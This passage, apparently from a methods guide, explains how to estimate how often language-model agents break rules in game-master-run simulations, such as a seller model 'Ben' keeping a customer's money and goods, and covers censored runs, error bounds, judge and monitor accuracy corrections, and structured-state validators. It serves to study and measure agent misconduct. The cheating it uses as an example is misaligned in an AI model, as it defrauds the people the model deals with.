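Cutting a run at its first error keeps everything that happened before the error. Statisticians call this censoring, because the observation stops before the outcome is known. Counting a censored run as free of violations makes the estimated rate too low. If Ben's chance of cheating is the same on every turn and comes to 5% over 50 turns, the 120 full runs should contain about 6 violations. The 80 faulty runs, cut halfway on average, should contain about 2, so the estimate would be 8 out of 200, or 4%, instead of 5%.

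The researcher can allow for the shorter runs by counting violations per turn played. Eight violations in 8,000 turns is 0.001 per turn, or about 5% over 50 turns. This works only if a run cut on turn 25 would have been as likely to contain a later violation as one that continued. If arguments cause errors and also lead sellers to keep the goods, many cuts will come just before a violation, and the estimate will still be too low. The estimate could also be too high, because some errors cut short only the runs of honest sellers. For example, the game master can put a delivered lantern back on the shelf only if the seller delivered it.

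#### Relabelling

To relabel a run, a reviewer lists the facts the verdict depends on and checks whether any came from the game master's error. In the lantern log, a violation recorded at the deadline would depend on the false sentence from turn 6, so the reviewer would change the verdict to "no violation".

But if Ana's accusation led Ben to refuse a later delivery, the reviewer can't tell whether he would have refused anyway. Such a run needs a third label, "unresolved", because forcing a yes or no would hide the reviewer's uncertainty.

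#### Resuming

Resuming means restoring the world and the players' memories as they stood after turn 5, writing a correct turn 6, and letting the models continue. The new continuation is only one sample of what could have happened.

A saved state can omit something needed to reproduce the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 states of a simulated tool environment in which tools sometimes failed at random, then continued each one with a fixed script and no language model. Five restored copies of each state, started with the same seed as the original run, always agreed with one another. But they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time, because the saved state did not include the program's position in its sequence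 of random numbers. When they saved that position too, all 24 matched the original run.

A researcher should compare a restored run with the original, not just with other restored copies. The comparison has to cover individual steps, because the final score was the same in all 24 cases even when the steps differed.

### Bounds on the violation rate

The researcher can also calculate how high and how low the violation rate could be, without choosing a verdict for the faulty runs. If none of the 80 contained a real violation, the rate is 4 out of 200, or 2%. If all of them did, it is 84 out of 200, or 42%. With $n$ runs, of which $f$ are faulty, and $v$ violations in the clean ones, the bounds are

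$$\frac{v}{n} \le \hat{t} \le \frac{v+f}{n}$$

where $\hat{t}$ is the share of the $n$ runs in which a player would have broken the property under a sound game master.

The width of the bounds is always $f/n$, the share of faulty runs, which is 40 percentage points here. More runs with the same share of faulty ones would not narrow them. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) notes that the statistician William Cochran tried such bounds on surveys with missing answers in 1953 but gave them up because they were often very wide. They are still worth reporting because they show how much of a more precise answer comes from assumptions.

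| Assumption about the 80 faulty runs | Violation rate |
|---|---|
| None | 2% to 42% |
| No error hid or prevented a violation | 2% to 11.5% |
| Ben cheats at most three times as often as in clean runs | 2% to 6% |
| Ben cheats at least as often as in clean runs, and at most three times as often | 3.3% to 6% |
| Ben cheats exactly as often as in clean runs | 3.3% |

The last row is the assumption behind discarding missing verdicts. Survey statisticians call such data "missing at random". *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) points out that this assumption produces a single number but may greatly reduce credibility, and that many weaker assumptions lie between it and no assumption at all.

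Researchers can check some of these assumptions. For the second row, they can read the attempted actions in the 61 faulty runs without a recorded violation and look for cases where the seller tried to keep the goods but the game master delivered them anyway. This would reveal violations that an error hid, but not ones it prevented. For the rows that compare cheating rates, they can look at the turns before the first error. If Ben already cheats twice as often in those turns as in the same turns of clean runs, the last row's assumption is hard to defend.

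Relabelling narrows the bounds without assuming how often Ben cheats in faulty runs. If reviewers settle 60 of the 80 faulty runs and find 3 real violations, the rate lies between 3.5% (7 of 200) and 13.5% (27 of 200), depending on how many of the 20 unresolved runs contain violations. This range assumes that the reviewers judged the 60 runs correctly.

The bounds describe only these 200 runs, so a claim about the simulation in general must also account for sampling variation. Using the exact binomial interval at each end widens the first row's range to about 0.5% to 49%. The bounds also assume that the 120 runs marked clean have no faults. If the auditor catches only 80% of faulty runs and raises no false alarms, its 80 detections imply about 100 faulty runs, including 20 of the 120 marked clean. In the worst case, the range for the 200 runs is then 0% to 52%.

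Comparisons between players are even more uncertain. *Local Asymptotics for Treatment Choice with Partial Identification* (2026) gives the sharpest possible bounds, due to Horowitz and Manski, on the difference between two groups when some outcomes are unusable. The width of the bounds is the sum of the two groups' shares of unusable outcomes. Suppose a second seller also has 80 faulty runs and cheats in 12 of the 120 clean ones. The second seller's cheating rate could be anywhere from 36 points below Ben's to 44 points above it.

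### Measuring the checkers

To replace the bounds with a corrected rate, the researcher has to know how often two kinds of verdict are wrong. One is the auditor's decision about whether a run contains a game-master error. The other is the record of violations, which the whole process produces, from the game master's narration to the monitor. The two have separate accuracies, so knowing that an auditor finds 80% of errors does not directly establish what share of real violations the record contains.

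For either kind of verdict, sensitivity ($\text{Se}$) is the share of real cases that it flags, and specificity ($\text{Sp}$) is the share of other runs that it does not flag.

#### Seeded errors

Planting errors in clean logs is the easiest way to measure the auditor's sensitivity, but the researcher must also run the auditor on the same logs before planting anything. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, planted single faults in correct runs of a simulated customer-support desk. One judge was given only the customer's request and the final reply. For four kinds of fault that left the reply unchanged, it flagged between 34% and 76% of the faulty runs, but it flagged the unaltered versions just as often, so it was not detecting the faults.

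A fairer score is the flag rate on altered logs minus the flag rate on their originals. When Mohammadi showed the same model every step and told it to check them all, it flagged all those faults and none of 100 clean runs. The false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.6%, at 95% confidence. If 5% of runs contained an error, about 40% of the flags could be false.

Planted errors can also be easier to find than real ones. In *RTLReviewBench* (2026), a test of models that review hardware designs, twelve models missed 9 of 504 artificial bugs and 28 of 504 bugs that a language model had made in the same designs. Mohammadi found a larger gap on a small sample, where the step-by-step judge caught 44 of 50 planted early stops but 6 of 13 early stops by a real agent.

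OpenAI's *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) reports a difference in the other direction, with bugs inserted by contractors being harder for people to spot than natural ones. However, its natural bugs were ones that somebody had already caught. Similarly, a researcher who plants copies of the game master's known errors gets realistic errors, but the test leaves out those that nobody has noticed.

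#### Blind review

A blind review measures the program's accuracy on real runs by having people judge a sample of them without seeing the program's verdicts. The sample has to include runs that the program did not flag. Otherwise the reviewers can find false alarms but no missed violations, which was the main weakness of NCP-Bench's human check.

Suppose reviewers read all 23 runs with a recorded violation and a random 60 of the other 177. They uphold 8 of the 23 and find one missed violation in the 60. Each of the 60 represents about three unflagged runs, so the estimated number of missed violations is $177 \times 1/60$, or about 3. The corrected rate is about 11 out of 200, or 5.5%, with a sensitivity of 73% and a specificity of 92%. Pooling the 83 reviewed runs without this weighting would instead give a sensitivity of 89% and a specificity of 80%.

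The estimate depends heavily on that one missed violation. If the reviewers had found none, the rate would be 4%, and if they had found two, it would be about 7%. Catching misses reliably requires reviewing many runs in which nothing happened. Reviewers also overlook things, as the two novelists did. When no reference is reliable, statistical methods can combine several imperfect tests, but they need extra assumptions about how the tests' errors are related. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* introduces these methods.

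Reviewing mainly difficult runs helps find faults in the program but gives misleading accuracy figures. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, checked an automatic scorer that looked for unsupported claims in models' answers. For one prompt, 67% of the scorer's positive labels were correct in a sample weighted towards hard cases, compared with 96% in a balanced sample.

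### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Epidemiologists have the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is with an imperfect test. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the standard correction in 1978. It starts from the contamination formula in the previous section, with $\text{Se} = 1-b$ and $\text{Sp} = 1-a$. If $t$ is the true violation rate and $p$ the recorded one,

$$p = \text{Se}\,t + (1-\text{Sp})(1-t)$$

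Collecting the terms that contain $t$ gives

$$p = t(\text{Se}+\text{Sp}-1) + 1 - \text{Sp}$$

and solving for $t$ gives the correction:

$$t = \frac{p+\text{Sp}-1}{\text{Se}+\text{Sp}-1}$$

For Ben's shop, with $p = 0.115$, $\text{Se} = 0.80$ and $\text{Sp} = 0.92$,

$$t = \frac{0.115+0.92-1}{0.80+0.92-1} = \frac{0.035}{0.72} \approx 0.049$$

The corrected rate is about 4.9%, less than half the recorded one.

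#### Uncertainty in the corrected rate

The number looks more precise than it is, because $p$, $\text{Se}$ and $\text{Sp}$ are all estimates. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply the correction to language models that grade other models' answers, and include all three sources of uncertainty. With $n$ runs in the study, $m_1$ reviewed runs that contain a real violation and $m_0$ that don't, the approximate variance is

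$$\text{Var}(\hat{t}) \approx \frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-t)^2\,\dfrac{\text{Sp}(1-\text{Sp})}{m_0} + t^2\,\dfrac{\text{Se}(1-\text{Se})}{m_1}}{(\text{Se}+\text{Sp}-1)^2}$$

If $\text{Se}$ and $\text{Sp}$ were known exactly, the 95% interval for Ben's shop would run from 0 to about 11%. If they are estimated from 50 reviewed runs with a violation and 100 without, Lee and colleagues' interval, which includes a small-sample adjustment, runs from 0 to about 14%.

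Almost all of the interval's extra width comes from the specificity, because $t^2$ is tiny when misconduct is rare. Lee and colleagues derive a rule for dividing the reviewing effort, which for Ben's shop works out to about five runs without a violation for every run with one. In their simulations, the interval contained the true value about 95% of the time.

If several runs share a scenario, the variance formula understates the uncertainty because those runs are not independent. The researcher can instead use a bootstrap, which recalculates the corrected rate on thousands of random resamples of the data. Each recalculation should resample whole scenarios and redraw $\text{Se}$ and $\text{Sp}$. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) did this with scientific papers in place of scenarios.

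Some studies only need to test whether the rate is below a limit. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) convert the limit into the recorded rate it would produce, then lower that rate to allow for uncertainty. For a limit of 10% in Ben's shop, the converted limit is $0.08 + 0.72 \times 0.10$, or 15.2%. With the same 150 reviewed runs and a 5% risk of wrongly passing Ben, the recorded rate would have to be below about 9.3%. It is 11.5%, so researchers can't claim that he cheats in fewer than 10% of runs, even though the corrected estimate is 4.9%.

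#### When the correction becomes unstable

The correction is very sensitive to specificity when most recorded violations are spurious. Ben's corrected rate is 7.4% if specificity is 0.94 instead of 0.92, 2.1% if it is 0.90, and negative if it is 0.88. A negative result means the record contains fewer violations than the false-alarm rate alone should have produced, so either the specificity estimate is too low or the count is low by chance. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), three of the four corrected rates for a film catalogue fell below zero because specificity was estimated from only three labels.

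The correction also becomes unstable when $\text{Se} + \text{Sp} - 1$, known as Youden's $J$, is small. Because the correction divides by $J$, an error in the numerator grows by a factor of 1.4 when $J$ is 0.72 and by a factor of 5 when $J$ is 0.2. When $J$ is zero, the record is equally likely to show a violation whether or not one happened, and no correction is possible.

If the researcher knows only that the specificity lies between 0.90 and 0.94, reporting the range 2.1% to 7.4% is more honest than reporting a single value from the middle. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) develops a maximum-likelihood method for cases like this, where the judge's exact error rates are unknown but limits on them are known.

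### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference takes a more direct route. It doesn't estimate sensitivity or specificity. Instead, reviewers check a random sample of runs, and the researcher subtracts the record's average error in that sample from the recorded rate in the rest:

$$\hat{t}_{\text{PPI}} = \hat{p} - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(\hat{Y}_j - Y_j)$$

Here $\hat{Y}_j$ is 1 if the record shows a violation in reviewed run $j$, $Y_j$ is 1 if the reviewers find one, and $m$ is the number of reviewed runs. Suppose the researcher runs 100 more simulations and has people review them all. The record shows 12 violations and the reviewers find 5, so the recorded rate is 7 percentage points too high. Subtracting 7 points from 11.5% gives 4.5%.

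A refinement called PPI++ starts from the reviewers' own rate and uses the unreviewed runs only as far as they help:

$$\hat{t}_{\text{PPI++}} = \bar{Y} + \lambda(\hat{p} - \hat{p}_{\text{rev}})$$

where $\bar{Y}$ is the violation rate that the reviewers found and $\hat{p}_{\text{rev}}$ the recorded rate in the runs they reviewed. The researcher chooses $\lambda$ to make the variance as small as possible. A good record earns a larger $\lambda$, and a useless one gets zero.

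Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared these methods in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* and proved that even the basic version has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen in large samples. Their formulas give the following standard errors for Ben's shop, with 100 reviewed runs, 200 unreviewed runs and a true rate of 5%.

| Method | Standard error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
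| Rogan–Gladen | 5.0 |
| Basic prediction-powered inference | 3.6 |
| The 100 reviewed runs alone | 2.2 |
| PPI++ | 2.0 |

Counting the violations that reviewers found in 100 runs (third row) is more precise than either of the first two methods, although they use three times as many runs. Ben's real violations are rare and the record contains many spurious ones, so the unreviewed runs add more noise than information. PPI++ gives those runs little weight, with a $\lambda$ of about 0.22, and gains only a little precision.

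Lee and colleagues found something similar when they tested seven model judges on Chatbot Arena, a collection of people's votes between chatbots' answers. None was accurate enough for the Rogan–Gladen correction to give an estimate with lower variance than human labels alone, but one judge was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

Rogan–Gladen is still useful when the reviewed runs are not a random sample of the study. For example, reviewers may have deliberately included many violations because a random sample contained too few. Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference is then biased if the true violation rate differs between the reviewed runs and the study. Rogan–Gladen remains valid if the record's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both.

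#### Corrections in a comparison between players

That last condition often fails when a study compares players, because a talkative seller can provoke more game-master errors than a terse one. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that a shared correction can then make the comparison less accurate. Two language models answered biology questions, and Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. One judge's raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both scores with the same sensitivity and specificity put it 33 points behind, with a confidence interval that excluded zero.

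The judge was much worse at grading Gemma's answers ($J$ = 0.09) than Qwen's ($J$ = 0.38). Correcting each model separately with Rogan–Gladen gave an interval more than 100 points wide. PPI++ put Gemma ahead by about 14 points, nearly three times the true difference. Fiedler recommends reporting each model's $J$ and the difference between the two, with intervals, before trusting any corrected comparison.

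Crayton reached a similar conclusion when comparing prompts. The automatic scorer had an overall $F_1$ score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.916, but its false-positive rate ranged from 2.6% under one prompt to 33.3% under another. For one pair of prompts, applying the Rogan–Gladen correction to each separately gave a difference of 3.2 points (interval −14.6 to 19.7). Having a second model label matched answers to both prompts gave 7.0 points (interval 2.1 to 11.8). The second model was also an imperfect reference, but the result suggests that reviewers should judge matched runs from both sellers instead of estimating each seller's error rates from a small sample.

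### What reviewers can't observe

All of these corrections assume that the reviewers' verdicts are correct. A reviewer can often recognise a spurious violation, but can't observe what the players would have done under a sound game master. Ben's refusal after Ana's accusation is an example of this problem.

If the reviewers count the refusal as a real violation, the corrected rate of 4.9% describes how the players behaved in the world as the game master narrated it, with mistakes in the record removed. It still includes misconduct that the game master's errors provoked. Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that labels assigned by reading a finished transcript cannot separate a cause of failure from something that merely happened alongside it. They want causal claims to rest on runs actually continued with the suspected cause removed.

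#### Paired runs

For each of the 20 unresolved runs, the researcher can have the program restore the last sound state and produce ten continuations with the game master's false sentence and ten with a corrected one. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026), a study of how agents manage their context, also keeps the earlier part of a run fixed, and explains that a complete rerun may diverge for reasons unrelated to the change.

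The continuations with the false sentence are the control group. Without them, the researcher might attribute a change to the repair when it came from random sampling. *ReplayRCA* (2026) reports an earlier experiment in which rerunning failed agents without guidance repaired 6.9% of the failures.

Suppose 60 of the 200 continuations with the false sentence contain a violation, and 20 of the 200 corrected ones do. The error raised the violation rate in these runs from 10% to 30%. At the 10% rate, the 20 unresolved runs would contain about 2 violations under a sound game master. Adding the 4 in clean runs and the 3 that reviewers upheld gives an estimate of 9 violations in 200 runs, or 4.5%. The 400 continuations come from only 20 runs, so the uncertainty is larger than it would be for 400 independent simulations.

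The two kinds of continuation should also have the same number of turns left. *Not Every Divergence Should Be Suppressed* (2026), which uses a similar design to study agents' mistakes, requires this and labels a case ambiguous when neither set of continuations gives a clear enough result. If the error changed a stored variable as well as the narration, the program must return to a state from before both changes. Otherwise the players will read corrected narration while the stored value for the till is still wrong.

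Paired runs can also start from the beginning, with the same scenarios and players under a different game master. If the violation rate drops from 11.5% to 6%, the choice of game master matters, but the second one may also make errors. If the rates agree, both may be making the same mistakes. A coded environment avoids this problem because its rules are known, but it covers only the actions its author anticipated, and players may behave differently when they have fewer options. It works best for checking a few scenes on which the property depends, such as payment and delivery.

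### What to report

The researcher should choose the treatment of faulty runs before seeing the verdicts. Fiedler also warns against picking whichever correction gives the most favourable result, and recommends weakening the claim when the accuracy figures are poor. A report on a violation rate should include:

1. The raw rate, with the number of runs, its confidence interval and the number of runs that somebody repeated or discarded.
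2. The game-master error rate for each class of error, per run and per 100 turns, with a separate count of errors that could have changed a verdict.
3. The treatment of faulty runs, with the number of unresolved ones and the raw rate for clean and faulty runs separately.
4. The bounds with no assumption about the faulty runs, followed by any narrower bounds and the assumption behind each.
5. The corrected rate, the method, and an interval that includes the uncertainty in the checkers' accuracy. For a comparison, this means the corrected difference and its own interval.
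6. The sensitivity and specificity of the auditor and of the violation record, for each player model, with the number of runs behind each figure and how the researcher selected them.

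## Preventing errors with structured state

Correcting a violation rate for game-master errors makes the rate less certain, so it is better to have fewer errors. The usual way to prevent them is to move some of the game master's decisions into a structured state component. This is code, or a record with fixed fields, that holds part of the world state and limits how the game master can change it. The table orders the main designs by how much they restrict the game master.

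| Design | What the game master still decides | How the lantern could still return to Ben's shelf |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt repeats the state every turn | Everything | The model overlooks a line in its prompt |
| Code updates grounded variables | What happens, and often whether to call the code | The variable is right, but the narration contradicts it |
| A program checks proposed changes | What to propose | The narration mentions the shelf without proposing a change |
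| A rule engine computes each outcome | The wording | The wording contradicts the computed outcome |
| A model writes a world program before the study | The wording | The wording contradicts the outcome, or the program has a wrong rule |

A single scenario can combine several of these, because, as Vezhnevets and colleagues explain, Concordia's components can mix code and model calls freely.

### Repeating the state in the prompt

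The simplest design puts a current list of facts in every prompt and relies on the model to follow them. This does not always prevent errors, since the narrators in NCP-Bench contradicted active facts that were in their prompts.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Stories Evolve*, tested a structured memory in 6,048 simulated stories of up to 20 steps, written by 12 models. In half the runs, a model call after each step listed the lasting changes, and code saved them in a record for later steps. Every run also kept the story's full text in its prompts. The consistency score was the estimated share of stories without a contradiction so far, averaged over the 20 steps. The memory changed this score by 0.3 points out of 100 for the six frontier models (interval −1.3 to 2.0) and lowered it by 5.6 points for six Qwen models.

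The memory also cut runs short. The share of planned steps completed fell by 14 percentage points for the frontier models and 18 for the Qwen models. In 1,021 runs, a failed memory update ended the story, and 12,672 later steps were lost.

The benefit may have been small partly because some current models had little room to improve. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 99 out of 100 for consistency across all the designs. The test was easy, though, because the player could only choose among options the story offered, and so could never claim to have a key it didn't have. The model judges also made mistakes, and agreed with human labels on about 86% of the stories in a check.

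A memory that summarises the history can introduce a different problem. Ma and colleagues compared plain GPT-4o-mini with HiAgent, which gives the same model a hierarchical memory, using the same auditor and the same 100 environments. HiAgent's runs averaged 30.05 turns instead of 22.16, so the table also gives the number of runs with each conflict per 100 turns.

| Conflict | GPT-4o-mini, share of runs | HiAgent, share of runs | GPT-4o-mini, per 100 turns | HiAgent, per 100 turns |
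|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a plot commitment | 26% | 4% | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| With an established fact | 60% | 59% | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| With the player's input | 13% | 38% | 0.6 | 1.3 |

HiAgent kept track of the plot much better. The share of runs with a fact conflict barely changed, although the number of conflicts per turn fell by about a quarter. But HiAgent ignored or replaced what the player attempted about twice as often per turn. Ma and colleagues suggest this happens because the memory condenses the player's concrete actions into abstract summaries, so the narrator misses what the player did.

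That trade might be acceptable for a storyteller, but it is a bad one for a study of conduct. If a summary reduces "Ben hides the lantern under the counter" to "Ben and Ana discuss the sale", the game master may then narrate an honest delivery. A researcher who adds a memory should therefore keep the latest attempted actions word for word.

### Letting code update the state

The next design stores variables in code and gives the game master functions for changing them. A function can reject an impossible request. In *You Have Thirteen Hours in Which to Solve the Labyrinth* (Song, Zhu and Callison-Burch, 2024), a player who had only a Super Strength potion asked to drink a Super Speed potion, and the function that uses up items returned a failure.

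Song and colleagues compared six versions of a game master for a tabletop game based on the film *Labyrinth*. GPT-4 played the game master and all the players in 24 scenes. Seven people rated how consistent the game master was with earlier turns and the game's state. For three of the versions, Song and colleagues also ran 30 tests in which the game master had to turn a short dialogue into the correct new state.

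| Version | State updates correct | Consistency rating |
|---|---|---|
| Functions for dice and for state | 42% | 4.38 |
| Function for dice only | Not tested | 3.89 |
| GPT-4 rewrites the state itself | 27% | 3.67 |
| No stored state | Not tested | 3.65 |
| Stored state that never changes | Not tested | 3.50 |
| Functions for state only | 46% | 3.42 |

Functions made correct updates more likely, but more than half of the updates were still wrong. Code does the arithmetic correctly, but the model still has to notice that something changed, choose the right function and fill in the right values. The version with the best test result had the lowest consistency rating. It called its state functions too often and introduced new situations before resolving old ones. Without the dice function, the players and game master could get stuck waiting for a roll that never came.

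GPT-4 is long out of date, and current models probably call functions more reliably. The results are still a reason not to judge a design by its update accuracy alone, because a short test can't reveal that the game master will stall on turn 12.

Later simulations have given models more tools. *Setting the DC* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a simulator of Dungeons & Dragons combat in which language models play the referee, the heroes and the monsters. According to UC San Diego, the researchers scored models on choosing correct actions and tracking resources, and plan to go beyond combat to full campaigns. The games site Mein-MMO reports in *Researchers let large AIs play Dungeons & Dragons* that every tested model got worse as play went on. If that is right, a game master with tools still needs to be tested over the full length of a run.

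Evaluations that treat game masters as entertainment are harder to use. In *CriticaLLM*, Berlaimont, Vanwichelen and colleagues (2026) present a game master that can run an entire tabletop game. They tested it with human players and measured how varied its plots and villains were, but neither result gives an error rate.

### Checking changes before they take effect

In the designs above, whatever the game master states becomes true unless a function rejects it. *Orchestrated Reality* (Huang, Li and Fang, 2026) describes a stricter arrangement, in which the model can only propose changes and a program accepts or rejects them. The world is stored as files in JSON, a common text format with named fields. The procedure is called Plan-Diff-Validate-Apply. Here is how it would handle turn 5 of the lantern log, when Ben hands Ana the lantern.

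1. Plan. A program collects the part of the state that matters for Ben's action, such as who holds the lantern and who is in the shop, and puts it in the prompt.
2. Diff. One model call returns the narration together with a list of proposed changes:

```json
{
  "narrative": "Ben says the lantern is full and hands it to Ana.",
  "delta": [
    {"path": "lantern.holder", "op": "set",
     "value": "Ana", "actor": "Ben"}
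  ]
}
```

3. Validate. The program puts each proposed change $\delta_i$ through three checks:

$$\text{Valid}(\delta_i) = \text{SchemaOK}(\delta_i) \land \text{PermOK}(\delta_i, c) \land \text{RuleOK}(\delta_i, \mathcal{R})$$

4. Apply. The program saves the valid changes together and computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the entire state. If anything alters the state between turns, the fingerprint no longer matches.

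The schema check tests whether the change has the right form. The field `lantern.holder` must exist, and "Ana" must be one of its permitted values, so a proposal to set it to "the customer" fails. The permission check tests whether the actor's list of permissions, $c$, allows it to change this field, and rejects the change by default. The rule check applies the rules of the world, $\mathcal{R}$. Here they might require that Ben has the lantern and that Ana is in the shop. The change passes all three checks, and Ana now has the lantern.

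The permission check also helps when a player writes another player's action into its own. If Ana's model writes that Ana holds out her coins "and Ben gladly gives her the lantern", the proposed change lists Ana as the actor. Ana has no permission to give away something that Ben holds, so the lantern stays with Ben until he acts.

#### Sales with several changes

Suppose Ana and Ben instead exchange coins and lantern in a single turn. The model proposes three changes: Ana's coins go from 10 to 4, Ben's go from 0 to 6, and the lantern goes to Ana. It misspells the lantern's field, so that change fails the schema check. Under Huang and colleagues' formula as written, the program applies whichever changes are valid, so Ben receives the coins and keeps the lantern. At the deadline, the monitor records a fraud caused by the validator.

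The checks also treat each change separately, whereas a conservation rule has to compare several. Taking 6 coins from Ana is wrong if nobody receives them, but that is visible only when the program looks at both balances. For a study of conduct, it is safer to accept or reject the whole set $\Delta_t$:

$$s_{t+1} = \begin{cases} \text{Apply}(s_t, \Delta_t) & \text{if every change is valid and the new state satisfies every invariant} \\ s_t & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

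where $s_t$ is the stored state after turn $t$. The invariants are the same formulas that a monitor would check after the run.

#### Rules that would prevent the misconduct

The rule check must not enforce the property the researcher is measuring. If $\mathcal{R}$ requires sellers to hand over what they sell, the validator will reject every attempt to cheat, and the violation rate will be zero whatever the players try. The permission check can have the same effect. For example, if players can change only their own belongings, theft is impossible. Permissions should therefore allow whatever a character could physically do, including things the character has no right to do.

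#### Errors that the checks miss

The original error on turn 6 could get past this pipeline. If the game master proposed moving the lantern to the shelf, the rule check would reject the change, because Ana only looked round the shop. But the game master could also write that the lantern stands on the shelf without proposing a change. The pipeline would then have nothing to validate, and Ana would receive the false sentence. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the pipeline doesn't validate the prose.

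Structured state also does not protect details that have no field. In one 24-turn session, a character's missing finger switched between his left and right hands because the stored state did not record which hand was affected.

It is unclear how many errors the pipeline prevents. Huang and colleagues describe work in progress, with about five informal testers over three months and a catalogue of 15 incidents that illustrate how the pipeline works. They also built a pilot comparison with a plain model and with a model that receives the stored state in each prompt, but it covered one to three scenes with single runs, and the model judge's verdicts varied so much that they report no effect size. The case for the design currently rests on its logic, which supports it well for stored variables but only weakly for prose.

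A researcher can close part of the gap by splitting the model call in two. The first call proposes changes without narration. After the program accepts or rejects them, the second call describes the resulting state. An auditor then compares the description with the stored values before any player sees it. This is easier than auditing free narration because the auditor has the correct values to check against.

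### Computing the outcome with a rule engine

A rule engine goes further and works out what happens, so the model only has to describe it. *DungeonBench* (2026), a benchmark of combat decisions, uses such an engine. Before each decision, the engine lists every legal option, and the model must return the identifier of one. The model in *DungeonBench* plays a fighter, not the game master, but a designer could give Ben's model a similar menu.

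A menu makes impossible actions very unlikely, but it can distort a study of misconduct. Listing "keep the money and the lantern" suggests cheating to a model that might not otherwise have cheated, while leaving it out prevents Ben from cheating at all. Free text avoids both problems, but something has to translate Ben's words into an action the engine supports.

Clerc, Lourdeaux and colleagues (2026), in *Creating Hybrid Interactive Narrative Systems with LLM*, use a language model for the translation. Their engine stores the world as a set of facts $w$. An operation $\eta$ has preconditions, facts that it adds and facts that it deletes. If the preconditions are all in $w$, the new state is

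$$\text{Result}(w, \eta) = (w \setminus \text{Del}_\eta) \cup \text{Add}_\eta$$

The operation for Ben handing Ana the lantern has the precondition that Ben has it. Running the operation deletes that fact and adds the fact that Ana has the lantern. When a player's command matches no existing operation, the model writes a new operation, and the engine runs it if its preconditions hold.

This keeps unexpected actions possible, but it also lets the model introduce errors again. Suppose Ben decides to lend Ana the lantern, and the model writes a new "lend" operation that adds "Ana has the lantern" but doesn't delete "Ben has the lantern". The precondition holds, so the engine runs the operation, and the lantern now has two holders. So besides checking preconditions, the program should test the uniqueness rule on the new state.

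Clerc and colleagues ran 100 sessions of a *Little Red Riding Hood* story with GPT-5 mini as both player and manager. Their most open design applied only 44% of the player's proposals unchanged, rejecting some because a precondition failed and replacing others with events of its own. A game master like that would be poorly suited to studying conduct, even if it kept its facts consistent.

### World programs written by a model

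Writing an engine by hand takes time, so some researchers have a language model write it. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (Lehrach and colleagues, 2025), a model translates a game's written rules and sample games into a Python program, which ordinary software then runs. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) notes that such a program gives the same result each time and that people can inspect and replay it, but that each new environment needs its own. Lehrach and colleagues point out that the program rules out illegal moves only if the model wrote it correctly.

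Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, show how far apart running and being correct can be. They asked five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, to write formal models of nine simple games, three times each. Of the 135 results, 134 passed a strict audit for things like missing states and probabilities that don't add up to 1. They then compared each valid result with a reference written by people. Coverage was the share of the reference that the result reproduced, precision the share of the result that the reference justified, and

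$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{coverage} \times \text{precision}}{\text{coverage} + \text{precision}}$$

The mean $F_1$ was 0.366, the median was 0.178, and 28 of the 134 matched the reference exactly.

In these games, the models mostly added things that didn't belong. All 27 of Claude Opus 5's results passed the audit, but its mean precision was only 0.142. In one game it allowed bids that the instructions had explicitly excluded, and the program grew to 101 states. When the descriptions were open-ended, most of the models instead left out things they should have included.

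A low $F_1$ doesn't always mean that a program is wrong. The comparison followed each game for only three steps, and it penalised differences in detail that might be harmless. A program for Ben's shop that distinguished a lit lantern from an unlit one would lose points without changing any verdict on delivery. But the audit isn't sufficient, so a researcher still has to check whether the program represents the right situation.

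Testing a program on random actions has a similar weakness. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) examines programs that pass such a test and concludes that accuracy on random play does not show that a program is adequate for real play, particularly when a game has rare rules. If one random action in a thousand involves the till after the closing bell, a program without the rule that locks the till would still score 99.9%. A player who wants to steal will try the till far more often, so the tests should concentrate on actions that could break the property.

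Djaffal and colleagues also found that identical prompts produced different programs. Only 4 of the 45 pairings of model and game matched the reference in all three attempts. When they added a country's name to descriptions of social situations, the structure of the programs changed. One model wrote an 8-state world for a case set in India and a 16-state world for the same case set in the United States. They generated only one program per version, so some of that difference may be chance. Such variation is still a serious risk for a study like the one on corruption under three constitutions, where separately written programs could differ for reasons unrelated to the constitutions. The safest course is to generate one program, have a person correct it, and use that copy in every run and condition.

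### Weighing the costs

Each step down the list of designs removes some of what makes a language-model simulation useful. If Ana offers to sing for the lantern, a rule engine without a singing action has to reject her offer or treat it as the wrong action. A sensible compromise is to let the game master narrate freely and check only the actions that would change a structured variable. Ana can then sing without a check, but the lantern moves only if Ben gives it to her.

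Validator mistakes also affect the violation rate. Suppose Ben's true rate of cheating is 5%, and in 1% of honest runs the program wrongly blocks his delivery until the deadline has passed. These runs add almost one percentage point to the recorded rate, about a fifth of the true rate. Unlike an odd sentence in the narration, a blocked delivery leaves the stored state consistent, so no invariant will fail. The log therefore has to record every rejection and the reason for it, and somebody should read a sample.

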